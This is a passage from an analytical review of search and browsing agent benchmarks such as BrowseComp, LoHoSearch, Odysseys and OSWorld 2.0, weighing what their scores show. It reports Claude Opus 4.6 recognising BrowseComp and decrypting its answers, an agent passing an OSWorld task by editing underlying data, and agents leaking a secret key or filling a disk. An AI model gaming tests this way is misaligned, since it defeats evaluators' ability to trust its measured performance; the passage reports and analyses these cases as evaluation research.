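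Testing the same Qwen2.5 model on longer tasks before and after Search-R1's HotpotQA training could show whether gains on HotpotQA carry over, but the closest available comparison combines two studies. On GAIA, Qwen2.5-32B with Search-o1 scored 28.2% in tests by Li and colleagues, and Search-R1-32B scored 28.6% in tests by Gao and colleagues, which suggests that the training didn't help. On xbench, the scores were 3.7% and 19.5%, which suggests that it did. Neither comparison is reliable, because the two teams' results for an agent that both tested differed by 8 points on GAIA and 15 on xbench.

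## Do harder search questions measure long-horizon ability?

To test whether HotpotQA scores predict performance on longer tasks, researchers need a longer test for comparison. BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, is a common choice. Agents usually search for much longer on each of its 1,266 questions than on a HotpotQA question, but a high BrowseComp score may not show that an agent can do sustained work.

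### Questions written backwards

BrowseComp's question writers started from a fact and worked backwards to a question (InfoQ, 2025). They typically combined several characteristics that each fit many things. They confirmed that GPT-4o, o1 and an early version of OpenAI's deep research agent all failed the question, and that the answer didn't appear on the first page of results for five different Google searches. They also aimed for questions that would take most people more than ten minutes to answer.

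*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) works through an example question that asks for the title of a research publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three authors, including one who was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another who has a PhD. The answer is "The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread".

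Three pages are enough to check this. The abstract, from May 2023, connects the world's breads with history and ritual. One author's staff page lists her post at an institute in West Bengal, and another's lists a PhD from Dublin. Finding the paper is much harder, because the question never mentions bread and a PhD rules out few researchers. An agent has to guess at subjects, search for papers on each and look up their authors.

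Finding the paper could take dozens of steps, but few of them depend on one another. An agent that wastes ten searches on cheese can still find the paper on bread. If it forgets which papers it has ruled out, it only has to repeat a search. But in the Xbox task, forgetting one price can make the final answer wrong.

Writing a question backwards from its answer also makes it hard to know whether the answer is unique. Someone who starts from the bread paper can easily confirm that it fits the clues, but can't easily rule out every other three-author paper on food. An agent that found another paper that fits would get no credit.

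When OpenAI's researchers released BrowseComp, they acknowledged that its short answers don't show whether an agent can write a good report and that its questions aren't typical of what users ask.

### Scores above 90%

OpenAI's Deep Research scored 51.5% on BrowseComp at launch, according to *LoHoSearch*, even though an early version had failed the questions while they were being written. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro was at 90.1% on Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* leaderboard. In September, OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5.

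The top three scores in that announcement are within 1.1 points of one another, and each has a margin of error of about 1.6 points. BrowseComp is therefore saturated, meaning the best systems score too high for it to separate them. Those systems still differ on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 18.1%. Comparing HotpotQA with BrowseComp would be of little help in judging whether HotpotQA can rank today's best agents.

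Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that some of the answers have also leaked into academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, which an agent can come across while searching. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers.

The leaks that Anthropic detected had little effect on the scores. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports 11 unintended solutions when several agents worked together. It blocked the leaked pages and ran those questions again. The system still got 8 right, so its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic also flagged 11 solutions, but the system got only 5 right on the second run, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. Corrections of this size matter only when two systems' scores are about as close as those of GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.

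It is harder to detect whether a model learned the answers during training. Chen and colleagues tested models on 830 BrowseComp questions without letting them search. GPT-5 got 26.2% right and o3 got 19.5%, while no other model got more than 7.5%. The researchers suggest these two models may have been trained on BrowseComp. Ordinary knowledge could explain part of the difference, but the questions are obscure, and the smaller gpt-5-mini got none right in the separate test of 100 questions.

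With a good search tool, GPT-5 scored 70.1% on the same 830 questions. If searching never made it miss a question it could answer from memory, it solved about 60% of the questions it couldn't answer from memory. BrowseComp reduces HotpotQA's problem of models answering from memory but doesn't remove it.

### How much the search tool matters

Most BrowseComp scores come from agents that use a commercial search engine, whose results change over time and whose ranking method is secret. Chen and colleagues replaced the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. They gave o3 each question and its answer and asked it to find pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the pages and looking for better ones. As distractors, the researchers added pages that turned up in searches related to each question.

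Of the 1,005 questions that reached the students, 175 failed the check, mostly because the students couldn't find adequate evidence. Some of the pages may have disappeared. But questions without good evidence probably account for part of the 9% that the best agents still get wrong on the original test.

Because the collection is fixed, researchers can change the search tool while keeping everything else the same. BM25 is a standard keyword method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a language model that converts each query and document into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The table shows the percentage of questions each agent answered correctly.

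| Agent | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 19.5 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | 14.3 | 36.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 35.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 19.0 | 28.7 |
| Search-R1-32B | 0.5 | 3.9 | 10.4 |

Replacing BM25 with the embedding model raised GPT-5's score by 14 points, about twice its lead over o3. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Sonnet 4 by 5 points with BM25 but lost to it by 8 with the embedding model, and both gaps are too large to put down to chance. A developer could therefore choose the wrong agent from a long test if the test uses a different search tool from the one the agent will use in practice.

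Scores also depend on how much of each document an agent can read. The agents in the table saw only the first 512 tokens of each document, to save money. When GPT-4.1 could also open whole documents, its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, although it opened fewer than two per question.

GPT-4.1 scored 93.5% when it received all the evidence documents at the start, so BrowseComp questions are hard mainly because the right pages are hard to find. Once an agent has about six relevant pages and nothing else, combining the facts is fairly easy, even for a model that doesn't reason at length before answering. This result doesn't show that remembering and sorting evidence are easy, because the model didn't have to pick those pages out from everything else an agent reads during a search.

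Search-R1-32B scored 64% on HotpotQA in tests by Gao and colleagues, but it did badly on BrowseComp-Plus because it barely searched, not because it failed partway through a long search. It made fewer than two searches per question, while GPT-5 made more than twenty. BrowseComp does measure persistence, which HotpotQA barely tests and which training with a limit of four actions does little to encourage.

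A collection of 100,195 documents is tiny compared with the web, which may make some questions easier. GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google's search, about 10 points less than with the embedding model on the fixed collection. *CORE* (2026) describes a newer version that uses a general web collection of 553 million documents. It includes a question only if that collection supports every hop. The paper also uses BrowseComp-Wikipedia, a set of 232 questions with evidence from Wikipedia.

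### Building questions from a graph

In June 2026, researchers at the Chinese company Meituan released LoHoSearch, a set of search questions meant to be harder than people can write. They argue that human writers choose familiar subjects and can't tell how many other things would fit a clue. So they wrote a program that builds questions from a graph of 7.62 million English Wikipedia articles and the 265 million links between them.

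The program measures how little a clue narrows the search. If article *A* links to article *B*, the search space of that link is

*S*(*A* → *B*) = {*e* : *e* has the same type as *A*, and *e* links to *B*}.

If *A* is an album and *B* is a producer, *S* contains every album whose article links to that producer. A larger set gives the agent more albums to rule out. The measure is rough because an article can link to a producer who had nothing to do with the album.

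In a tree question, the answer links to three intermediate entities, and each of these links to one or two more. Each of the three links from the answer must have a search space of more than three. Any two of them together must leave more than one candidate, and all three must leave only the answer. For example, suppose that the answer is R and that the three clues fit these sets:

- {R, a, b, c}
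- {R, a, d, e}
- {R, b, d, f}

An agent that uses only the first two clues has to guess between R and a. Any other pair of clues also leaves it guessing, but all three together single out R. Each set in this toy example has four members, the minimum required. That is a low minimum for a test built around large search spaces, although the real sets can be much bigger.

One of the published tree questions asks for an album with singles from another album by a group that came from a television talent show. The album it asks for also has a track by someone who shares a name with an award winner, and tracks by a producer who studied a subject that the question describes but doesn't name (evidently social work). The answer is *The Best of No Angels*. An album of a pop group's earlier singles is probably a greatest-hits collection, so an agent might take a shortcut and try one talent-show group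 after another. The clue about the shared name probably comes from the kind of note Wikipedia uses to tell namesakes apart, and it's hard to imagine a user supplying it.

The 262 graph questions connect ten entities more densely, often in loops, so an agent can't always solve one part and then move on. The program keeps a graph question only if a search of the whole graph finds no other set of entities with the same types and links. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 8.0% of the graph questions and 11.9% of the 282 tree questions. With so few questions of each kind, the difference could be due to chance.

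The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 then wrote vague descriptions of the links, and the developers checked that neither a search engine nor a model could identify the links directly. Several search agents looked for alternative answers. Finally, human reviewers approved 75.5% of the remaining questions unchanged, approved 22.3% after small wording changes and rejected 2.2%.

GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 34.74%, followed by DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 15.99%, with Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 close behind. The developers chose each family's best model on BrowseComp, so all of these were strong search agents by that measure. Opus 4.6 scored 15.62% here, compared with the 83.73% Anthropic reports for a single agent on BrowseComp, although the harnesses differ. The models used their default settings, so GPT-5.5 and the Claude models ran without a reasoning mode. All of the models predate GPT-6 Astra, and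 newer models may do much better.

### Sustained work or fresh starts?

The most informative experiment in *LoHoSearch* compares ways of handling a full context window. The agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had a 200,000-token window. When the window was 80% full, the software either summarised the search so far and continued from the summary, or discarded every earlier tool call and started again with only the question. Some versions also had a verification step that checked whether a proposed answer met all the conditions before the agent submitted it. Scores are in percent.

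| Strategy | BrowseComp | LoHoSearch |
|---|---|---|
| No context management | 58.84 | 10.02 |
| Summarise | 63.90 | 11.31 |
| Discard everything | 67.10 | 12.41 |
| Summarise and verify | 67.81 | 15.35 |
| Discard everything and verify | 72.87 | 16.82 |

The best context-management strategy added 14.0 points on BrowseComp and 6.8 on LoHoSearch, a large gain for an agent that started at 10%. Measured by successes per failure, the strategy helped about equally on both tests. The ratio rose from 1.43 to 2.69 on BrowseComp, an increase of 88%, and from 0.11 to 0.20 on LoHoSearch, an increase of 82%. The smaller point gain on LoHoSearch is therefore weak evidence for the developers' conclusion that its longer searches expose fundamental limits in current context management.

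Verification added 4 to 6 points on both tests, whichever strategy it was combined with. One likely reason is that DeepSeek-V4-Flash estimated its own accuracy poorly. Its stated confidence on LoHoSearch differed from its accuracy by 48 points on average. If it was overconfident throughout, its confidence averaged about 58% while its accuracy was 10%. An overconfident agent will often submit a wrong answer when it should keep searching.

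The benefit of discarding everything is more surprising, because the agent loses every fact it has found and every candidate it has ruled out. If success depended on building up evidence over a long search, restarting should score much worse than keeping a summary, but it scored slightly higher on both tests. On the bread question, restarting could help because the agent may have spent its first attempt searching for cheeses, and a summary might lead it to continue.

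The developers also ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash 16 times on each LoHoSearch question. It got 9.3% right on a single attempt, and at least one of the 16 attempts was right on 38.3% of questions. If every question had the same 9.3% chance each time, that figure would be

1 − (1 − 0.093)¹⁶ ≈ 79%.

The real result fits better if the agent had about a 24% chance on 39% of the questions and no chance on the rest. In that case, two independent attempts, with a perfect judge to choose between the answers, would score

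0.39 × (1 − 0.76²) ≈ 16%.

The agent scored almost exactly that when it discarded everything and verified its answers. This model of the questions is crude, but it shows that one extra attempt and a good check could explain the whole gain, even if the agent got no better at sustaining a search.

The 38.3% is also higher than what a user would get, because the user doesn't know which of the 16 answers is right. When the developers picked the answer in which the agent was most confident, the score was 24.6%, which is less than three times the score of a single attempt for 16 times the work.

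Starting over works on these tests because one lucky search can lead to the whole answer, which is then easy to check. It doesn't help when an agent has to accumulate results. Suppose an agent's context fills up after three shops on the Xbox errand. If it discards everything, it has to visit the same three again and will run out of room at the same point, so even sixteen attempts won't produce a comparison of four shops.

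Other evidence suggests that keeping information does help on BrowseComp. In *AgentFugue*, Hu, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran two copies of an agent on the same question. Each time a copy filled a set amount of context, a smaller model replaced that text with a note on what that copy had established, tried and ruled out. The other copy could read the note and ask for details. On a sample of 200 BrowseComp questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 56.2% alone, 59.0% when a coordinator split the search between agents and combined their results, and 71.2% when the two copies shared notes.

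The notes seem to have added about 12 points beyond parallel searching alone, just outside the margin of error for 200 questions. Besides sharing information, they also freed space in each agent's own context. Hu and colleagues also trained the note-writing model to raise task success, whereas the summaries in LoHoSearch's experiment may just have been poor. Sharing notes raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 15 points, while discarding everything and verifying raised it by 14. Large gains on BrowseComp can therefore come with or without memory, although the two studies used different tools and questions, so their results don't show that the methods are equally good.

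A fairer experiment would give an agent a fixed number of tool calls and compare its score on one search with notes to its score on several searches without them. If the scores were the same, the benchmark would be rewarding repeated attempts. LoHoSearch tested roughly these two strategies but didn't report how many calls each used, so an agent that restarted may simply have searched more.

### Faults that look like difficulty

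A low score on LoHoSearch doesn't always mean the search was hard. LoHoSearch ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on each question several times and removed those it answered correctly more than once. Ambiguous questions and questions with wrong reference answers are especially likely to pass this filter, since an agent fails them however well it searches. Later checks were meant to remove these, but they can't have caught them all. HotpotQA chose its "hard" questions in a similar way, with the same drawback.

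The filter may also favour some models over others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and V4-Flash probably share some of DeepSeek-V3.2's weaknesses, so questions chosen because V3.2 failed them may be unusually hard for these two models. The developers warn about bias towards particular model families, which implies that this could explain part of GPT-5.5's large lead. They could test this by filtering the original pool with a model from another company and checking whether the ranking changed.

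The human reviewers confirmed a unique answer for 70.8% of the questions. For the other 29.2%, or about 159 questions, they found no alternative but couldn't rule one out. The graph doesn't guarantee uniqueness because it covers only links in English Wikipedia, so it can miss an album that has no article or whose article doesn't link to the producer. Rewriting a precise link as a vague description can also make other answers fit. Reporting scores separately for the confirmed and unconfirmed questions would show whether this uncertainty matters.

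The benchmark is also limited by its reliance on Wikipedia. Its developers criticise HotpotQA for its closed domain, but their own answers and clues all come from one site, even though the agents can search the whole web. The agents never need to reconcile sources that disagree or judge whether a page is reliable. The length of the search also depends on the tools. An agent that has to check hundreds of albums one by one faces a long search. But Wikipedia can list every page that links to a given article, so an agent that had identified the three intermediate entities could compare three lists and find the answer in a few steps.

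### Asking for many facts

Questions in HotpotQA, BrowseComp and LoHoSearch each have one short answer. WideSearch tasks require agents to collect many parallel facts and combine them. An agent needs every item, so it can't complete the task with one lucky search.

The scores depend heavily on how strictly a judge counts success. *LoHoSearch* gives 5% as the best success rate on WideSearch, while Hu and colleagues report scores between 62% and 74%. The agents differ, but the higher scores almost certainly include partial credit for individual items, while the 5% counts only complete answers. Both could describe the same performance, because an agent that gets each of 100 items right 97% of the time, independently, will get all of them right on only about 5% of tasks.

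The items in a wide task don't depend on one another, so a 5% success rate may reflect thoroughness and strict grading more than an agent's ability to sustain a plan.

*VeriWeb* (VeriGUI Team, 2025) combines wide and deep searches in 302 tasks. An agent might first have to list all films that earned over a billion dollars, then identify the one with the highest return, its most important award and the city where it received the award. The tasks average 4.3 parts, each with a checkable answer. People took an average of 272.5 steps per task, but these were clicks and keystrokes in recorded demonstrations, so they can't be compared with tool calls.

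Google's deep research agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro got the most tasks fully right, at 10.3%, and got 35.3% of the individual items right. GPT-5 with a simple search tool did about as well, at 9.9% and 32.5%. The models are from 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the test's design is still useful because it can show where an agent fails.

The team tested agents on the first part of each task alone, then gave them the correct result for that part and asked them to finish the rest. GPT-5 with the search tool completed 23.2% of the first parts. It completed 15.6% of tasks when given the correct first result, compared with 9.9% when it started from the beginning. Mistakes in the opening list explain only some of its failures, since it still failed most tasks when given a correct list.

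If success on the two stages were independent, GPT-5 would have completed 3.6% of whole tasks (0.232 × 0.156). It did better, probably because some tasks are easier at both stages and because the first list doesn't always need to be perfect. An agent that misses a few billion-dollar films can still find the most profitable one. The chains of software requests in *APIFlow-Bench* showed the same pattern.

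Agents on VeriWeb also failed differently from agents on BrowseComp. For GPT-5 with a search tool, a model judge classified 46% of the errors as false information, 42% as incomplete results, and only 6% as failures to retrieve the information. In one task about the most expensive oil paintings, an agent included Andy Warhol's *Shot Sage Blue Marilyn*, which is a silkscreen, and gave only one painting for each year. It had found relevant pages but hadn't checked every condition or covered everything the task required. An agent could be excellent at finding a single obscure paper and still make both mistakes.

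## What do tests built from real browsing add?

The tasks in VeriWeb, BrowseComp and HotpotQA all end with an answer, and nothing an agent does on the way changes the web. Much of what people do in a browser does change something, such as filling in forms, booking rooms and sending messages, and an agent can make mistakes when it does these things for them.

*WebDS* (Hsu, Yam and colleagues, 2026) compares several benchmarks and lists HotpotQA as having multi-hop questions and free text, but not web navigation, work across several sites, actions, or tools such as Python. A HotpotQA agent with a search tool does move between pages, but it never has to fill in a form or buy anything.

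In HotpotQA, an agent that opens the wrong page only wastes a step, but an agent that shops online can spend someone's money on the wrong item. *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* describes an imagined example. The agent has to buy wireless headphones for under $200 and finds a pair at $179, but a cookie banner covers the "Add to Cart" button. It clicks "Accept" on the banner and treats that click as having added the headphones to the cart. When it finds the cart empty, it searches again and starts to check out with a $350 wired pair.

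A browsing task can also require the agent to make something. A user may want a spreadsheet listing ten surgeons, with each surgeon's profile page open in a tab. An agent that finds all ten but never makes the spreadsheet has failed, although it would pass a test graded only on the names.

### From copied websites to live ones

WebArena, released in 2023, tests agents on working copies of websites that researchers host themselves. Every agent sees the same pages, and a program can check what the agent changed. *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* reports a success rate of roughly 50% for frontier agents. Hsu and colleagues report 45.7% for AgentOccam with GPT-4o, the best open-source agent on WebArena in May 2025.

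Some of the failures come from the grading. Hsu and colleagues criticize WebArena for rigid checks that small variations can break. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) found that the grading rules in common web benchmarks tend to miss some of the agents' successes. A copied site also leaves out many of the real web's problems, such as pages that change or fail to load.

Online-Mind2Web moved the test to live websites, with 300 tasks across 136 sites. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) introduced the benchmark and reported human evaluations of six agents. Many recent agents did worse than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, and even OpenAI's Operator completed only 61% of the tasks.

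That gap has closed. Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* lists 97.7% as the best human-judged score, achieved by an agent from the company Hark in August 2026. Yutori's own agent scored 97.3%, according to Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation*. The remaining failures may have little to do with ability. Browser Use's *Online-Mind2Web benchmark* attributes that company's few failures to unavailable or changed sites and to ambiguous instructions.

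Online-Mind2Web is therefore saturated, but its tasks are short. OSU NLP, the research group that runs the leaderboard, counts a task as hard if it took a person 11 or more steps, and Hark's agent completed all of the hard tasks. The best agents can evidently handle tasks of that length on live websites, but these results don't show how they do on longer ones.

Older results on the same tasks hint that agents with similar overall scores can perform differently on longer tasks. On Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* leaderboard, Claude Computer Use 3.5 scored 29.0% overall and Agent-E scored 28.0%. Agent-E did better on medium tasks (26.6% to 20.3%) but worse on hard ones (6.8% to 14.9%). Only some of the 300 tasks are hard, so the 8-point gap on those could be chance.

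Mind2Web 2, also from 2025, tests deep research agents, which search the live web and write a report with citations. Its 130 tasks took over 1,000 hours of human work to build. It also addresses how to grade long answers that change over time. But its agents still submit text, as on BrowseComp. Neither Yutori's list of leaderboards nor OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra includes a score for it.

### Making long tasks out of short errands

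Odysseys, released in April 2026, has longer tasks on live sites. Jang and colleagues recruited 248 people in the US and UK and gave them an application that read their Chrome browsing history. The application used Chrome's own method to sort visited pages into "journeys", and the participants described each journey as they would to an AI tool.

This produced 2,380 journeys. A language model judged 71.8% of their descriptions inaccurate. For example, someone might write "find a good laptop" when the history showed a single product page. After the model rewrote the descriptions and the researchers reviewed them, 696 journeys remained.

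Most of these were short errands on one site. To build longer tasks, the researchers grouped related errands and gave GPT-5.4 a list of 12 to 24 at a time. The model chose some, put them in order, and wrote a request, a plan and a rubric (a list of separate requirements for grading the task). This produced 90 tasks, and the researchers wrote another 30 from their own queries.

The last 80 tasks were made differently. GPT-5.4 expanded a single errand into a task that might take hours. For example, a check on whether Marriott has rentals in Taiwan could become a comparison of every kind of hotel for a future trip there. In a second round, GPT-5.4 judged the expanded tasks and narrowed them to 567 candidates. People then reviewed the strongest and kept 80.

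So 170 of the 200 tasks got their length from a model. The browsing histories supplied the goals, but they aren't evidence that people do such long sequences of work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks, reports that a language model asked to propose tasks invented unrealistic files, strung unrelated operations together and left loopholes in the grading. Jang and colleagues inspected every chained task, which should have removed the worst cases. Their automatic filter was lenient, though, because GPT-5.4 rated the coherence of its own tasks and the filter rejected only those below 2 out of 5.

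### Thirty stadiums in a hundred steps

One of the hard tasks is to plan a summer trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums. The agent starts on MLB.com and picks one real game at each stadium, preferably with Shohei Ohtani, Aaron Judge or Ronald Acuña Jr. playing. It uses Google Flights to work out the order of the stops and compares flying with driving for each leg. For every game night, it finds a hotel on Booking.com, within about two miles of the stadium if possible, and a local restaurant on Yelp. Finally, it writes everything up in an online document with running totals and leaves the most useful pages open.

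Jang and colleagues publish two of the requirements. The itinerary must include all 30 stadiums, each with an official date and matchup. It must also give a complete sequence of visits, with the cheaper way to travel between each pair of stops.

Parts of this task depend on one another in a way that the parts of a HotpotQA question never do. Once every stadium has a date, the order of the stops is fixed. An agent that picks games for their star players may find that its traveller has to cross the country every other day, and it should then go back and change some dates. However, even a terrible route could meet both published requirements if it was complete.

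Most of the work is repetition. The trip needs 89 searches (29 for flights, 30 for hotels and 30 for restaurants), not counting the work of checking baseball schedules and writing the itinerary. Finding a hotel in Denver doesn't depend on finding a restaurant in Boston, so the task is more like looking up the opening hours of thirty museums than its length suggests.

It is also nearly impossible to finish within the 100-step limit that Jang and colleagues set. Each search takes several actions, and Opus 4.6 performed only one action per step. On tasks with 10 to 30 places to visit, both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 tended to get stuck in the first phase, such as collecting schedules, and every one of these tasks scored zero. The researchers see this as a weakness in dividing effort among many subtasks, but even an agent that divided its effort perfectly would have run out of steps.

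### What the scores depend on

A model judge checked each requirement separately. The table gives the results in percent. The last three columns show how often an agent met every requirement on the 45 easy, 46 medium and 109 hard tasks.

| Agent | Every requirement met | Average share of requirements met | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5 | 68.9 | 97.8 | 71.7 | 11.0 |
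| GPT-5.4 | 33.5 | 55.4 | 80.0 | 58.7 | 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.0 | 49.8 | 82.2 | 50.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.5 | 42.6 | 31.1 | 17.4 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.5 | 38.4 | 22.2 | 19.6 | 1.8 |

Opus 4.6 led at every level of difficulty. The other models completed too few hard tasks to be ranked by that count, with four for GPT-5.4, five for Qwen3.5-9B and two for Sonnet 4.6. The average share of requirements met on the hard tasks is more useful, and it was 53.2% for Opus 4.6 and 33.8% for GPT-5.4.

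The drop from easy to hard reflects more than length, because the hard tasks also differ from the others in how the researchers made them. All 80 of the tasks that GPT-5.4 expanded from single errands count as hard.

The step limit seems to have affected Opus 4.6's results more than anything else did. When Jang and colleagues raised the limit from 100 to 200, the share of tasks Opus 4.6 completed rose from 44.5% to 76.5%. On 76 hard tasks that they also gave to Qwen3.5-9B, Opus 4.6's completion rate rose from about 10% to 65%. Qwen3.5-9B completed one of these tasks within 100 steps and no more in the next 100.

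Opus 4.6 was still improving at the end of the longer runs, from 67.0% at 180 steps to 76.5% at 200. The project's website describes performance as levelling off well short of full completion, which is fair for the first 100 steps but not for these longer runs. The researchers don't give 200-step results for GPT-5.4. It often stopped early, so the longer limit might have helped it less than Opus 4.6 and widened the gap between them.

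Opus 4.6 would have completed only 86% of the tasks even if every run that reached 200 steps had gone on to succeed. Some of its failures came from poor decisions about what to do next. While planning a birthday weekend in New York, it spent 140 steps comparing hotel rates and looking up baseball games, and never wrote the summary the user wanted. In a task about clinical trials, it opened seven or eight relevant pages, then switched to a script that fetched the data directly. It never filled in the document and met none of the task's seven requirements.

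### Rewarding speed

Opus 4.6 took about 30 minutes and $2.50 for a run of 100 steps, so Jang and colleagues also measured efficiency. If an agent meets a share *s*ᵢ of the requirements on task *i* in *n*ᵢ steps, its trajectory efficiency over *N* tasks is

(1/*N*) Σ *s*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ.

GPT-5.4 scored 1.15% and Opus 4.6 scored 1.06%. An agent that met every requirement in exactly 50 steps each time would score only 2%, so these low figures aren't marks out of 100.

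The measure can also reward agents for quitting early. An agent that meets one of six requirements in five steps and then quits scores 3.3% on that task, higher than an agent that meets all six in 50 steps. GPT-5.4 mini scored 1.12%, almost as high as GPT-5.4's score, although it completed less than a third as many tasks.

GPT-5.4's lead also depends on measuring efficiency per model call. If it were measured per action, GPT-5.4 would score roughly 0.57% and Opus 4.6 would stay at 1.06%.

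In May 2026, Jang and colleagues' project website still listed 44.5% as the best score, although others had already reported a higher one. *Webwright* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness in which the agent works from a terminal and controls the browser by writing code. *Microsoft Research Releases Webwright* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 60.1% on Odysseys with this harness, compared with 33.5% when it used screenshots to decide where to click.

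A gain of 27 points with the same model would show that much of the difficulty lay in operating the browser rather than in planning a long task. But 60.1% of 200 tasks is 120.2, which isn't a whole number. The figure may come from several runs, leave out a couple of tasks, or be the average share of requirements met. If it is the average share, it should be compared with 55.4%, and the gain is less than 5 points.

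### How much is left for the agent to work out?

The instructions in Odysseys average 272 words. Before the final review, a model rewrote the tasks to name particular sites and add details such as zip codes and price ranges. The stadium task names MLB.com, Google Flights, Booking.com and Yelp, in the order the agent should use them. Such instructions give the agent much of the route, as path hints do in HotpotQA.

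The participants in this study mostly didn't write long instructions, though some users do. They described their errands as they would to an AI tool, and the researchers replaced many of the descriptions because they were vague or didn't match the pages. This made the tasks possible to grade, but it also removed one difficulty of real requests, that the agent has to decide where to look. A few tasks keep some of this difficulty. In one, the agent has to compare the ten most popular banana bread recipes online and combine the best three into a new one, without being told which sites to use.

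The parts of a task may also have little to do with one another. In one easy task, the agent finds a recipe for roasted Brussels sprouts, checks whether Le Creuset sells a certain pot in light green, and plays a video about installing a dishwasher. The recipe is supposed to inform the choice of pot, but the agent can check the colour without it, and the video is unrelated to either. When chaining, GPT-5.4 was told that at least 30% of the steps should depend on an earlier one, so two dependent steps are enough in a six-step task. Testing the parts separately, as the VeriWeb team did, would show how much of the difficulty comes from joining them.

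When a model makes one step of a task depend on another, the connection can be artificial. In one medium task, the agent looks up the monthly cost of leasing a Tesla in Los Angeles, then looks for a home to rent at about the same price, and for trailers under $10,000 as a fallback. The agent does have to remember the lease price for the second search, but few people would probably look for a home this way.

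Odysseys also leaves out most side effects. Because the agents work on live websites, Jang and colleagues kept to tasks that involve reading, searching and comparing, and avoided purchases and form submissions. This was sensible, since each run could otherwise make real bookings. But it means that the imagined mistake with the headphones can't do any harm in this benchmark.

Live sites also make the scores hard to repeat. In one task, the agent must find the snowfall shown on a winter forecast graphic, which may not exist in July. If a site blocks an agent, the judge marks the requirement as failed, so an agent's score depends partly on which sites block it.

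Sometimes the grading is too lenient. One task was to find the next three classes at a yoga studio in Fresno. When the studio's website didn't load, Opus 4.6 found an archived copy from June 2024 and reported the timetable from that. The run scored 100%, and Jang and colleagues present it as an example of resourcefulness. The workaround was clever, but a timetable almost two years old isn't a reliable guide to this week's classes, and the user might turn up for one that no longer exists.

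### Forms, files and side effects

OSWorld 2.0 avoids many of these problems by not using the live web. Its 108 tasks take place on a computer with ordinary desktop software and 31 websites that its developers host, including copies of email, banking and team chat services. An agent can therefore submit a form or send a message without affecting anyone. The median task would take a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

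The developers required tasks to be difficult because their steps depend on one another, and rejected tasks that only joined unrelated pieces. In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It reads the rules in a PDF, finds the receipts in an email account, and matches them to charges on a bank's website. Some of the employee's details appear only in an earlier claim. A new email can arrive while the agent is working and change what it should submit, and if the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user. Combining these records is similar to answering a multi-hop question, but the agent also has to enter the facts in the correct fields of a form.

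For some tasks, the developers also check for damage that an answer to a question can't reveal. In one run, an agent pushed a project to a code-sharing site and exposed a secret key in one of the files. In another, an agent noticed that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk.

Each task has 27 checkpoints on average. The full-completion score is the share of tasks on which the agent passed every checkpoint, while the partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed. Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent in the June 2026 paper, completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. Success fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks that would take a person less than 45 minutes, and none that would take more than 163 minutes.

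Scores have risen quickly since then. By early December, Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5 at 44.33% for full completion, with a partial score of 77.67%. A second listed run of the same model at the same effort setting reached only 31.43% full completion. Steel.dev warns on its *OSWorld 2* page that releases of the benchmark differ in their tasks and grading, which may explain some of this 13-point gap.

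OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, at roughly 40 minutes per task. This is a partial score, which can be much higher than the share of tasks completed. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, runs with partial scores between 68% and 74% completed 31 to 39% of tasks. GPT-6 Astra probably completed a similar share, although OpenAI doesn't give the number.

OpenAI's 40-minute figure can't be compared directly with the 1.6 hours a person would need. It comes from a simulation of the model's speed and includes tasks the model didn't finish, which can take less time because steps are left out.

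OpenAI used only the tasks that work without an internet connection. These can still involve websites, because the developers host their own, so the result is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can make progress on long tasks with forms, files and records that have to agree. It provides little evidence of whether the model can handle a live site that blocks it or has recently changed. Agents can also complete tasks in ways that the real web doesn't allow. On at least one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent could succeed by editing the underlying data instead of using the program on the screen, which a visitor to someone else's website can't do.

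Sonnet 4.6 completed 31.0% of tasks on Odysseys and 8.3% on OSWorld 2.0. The two benchmarks might still rank agents in the same order, but their papers have no other model in common, so the published results don't show whether they do.

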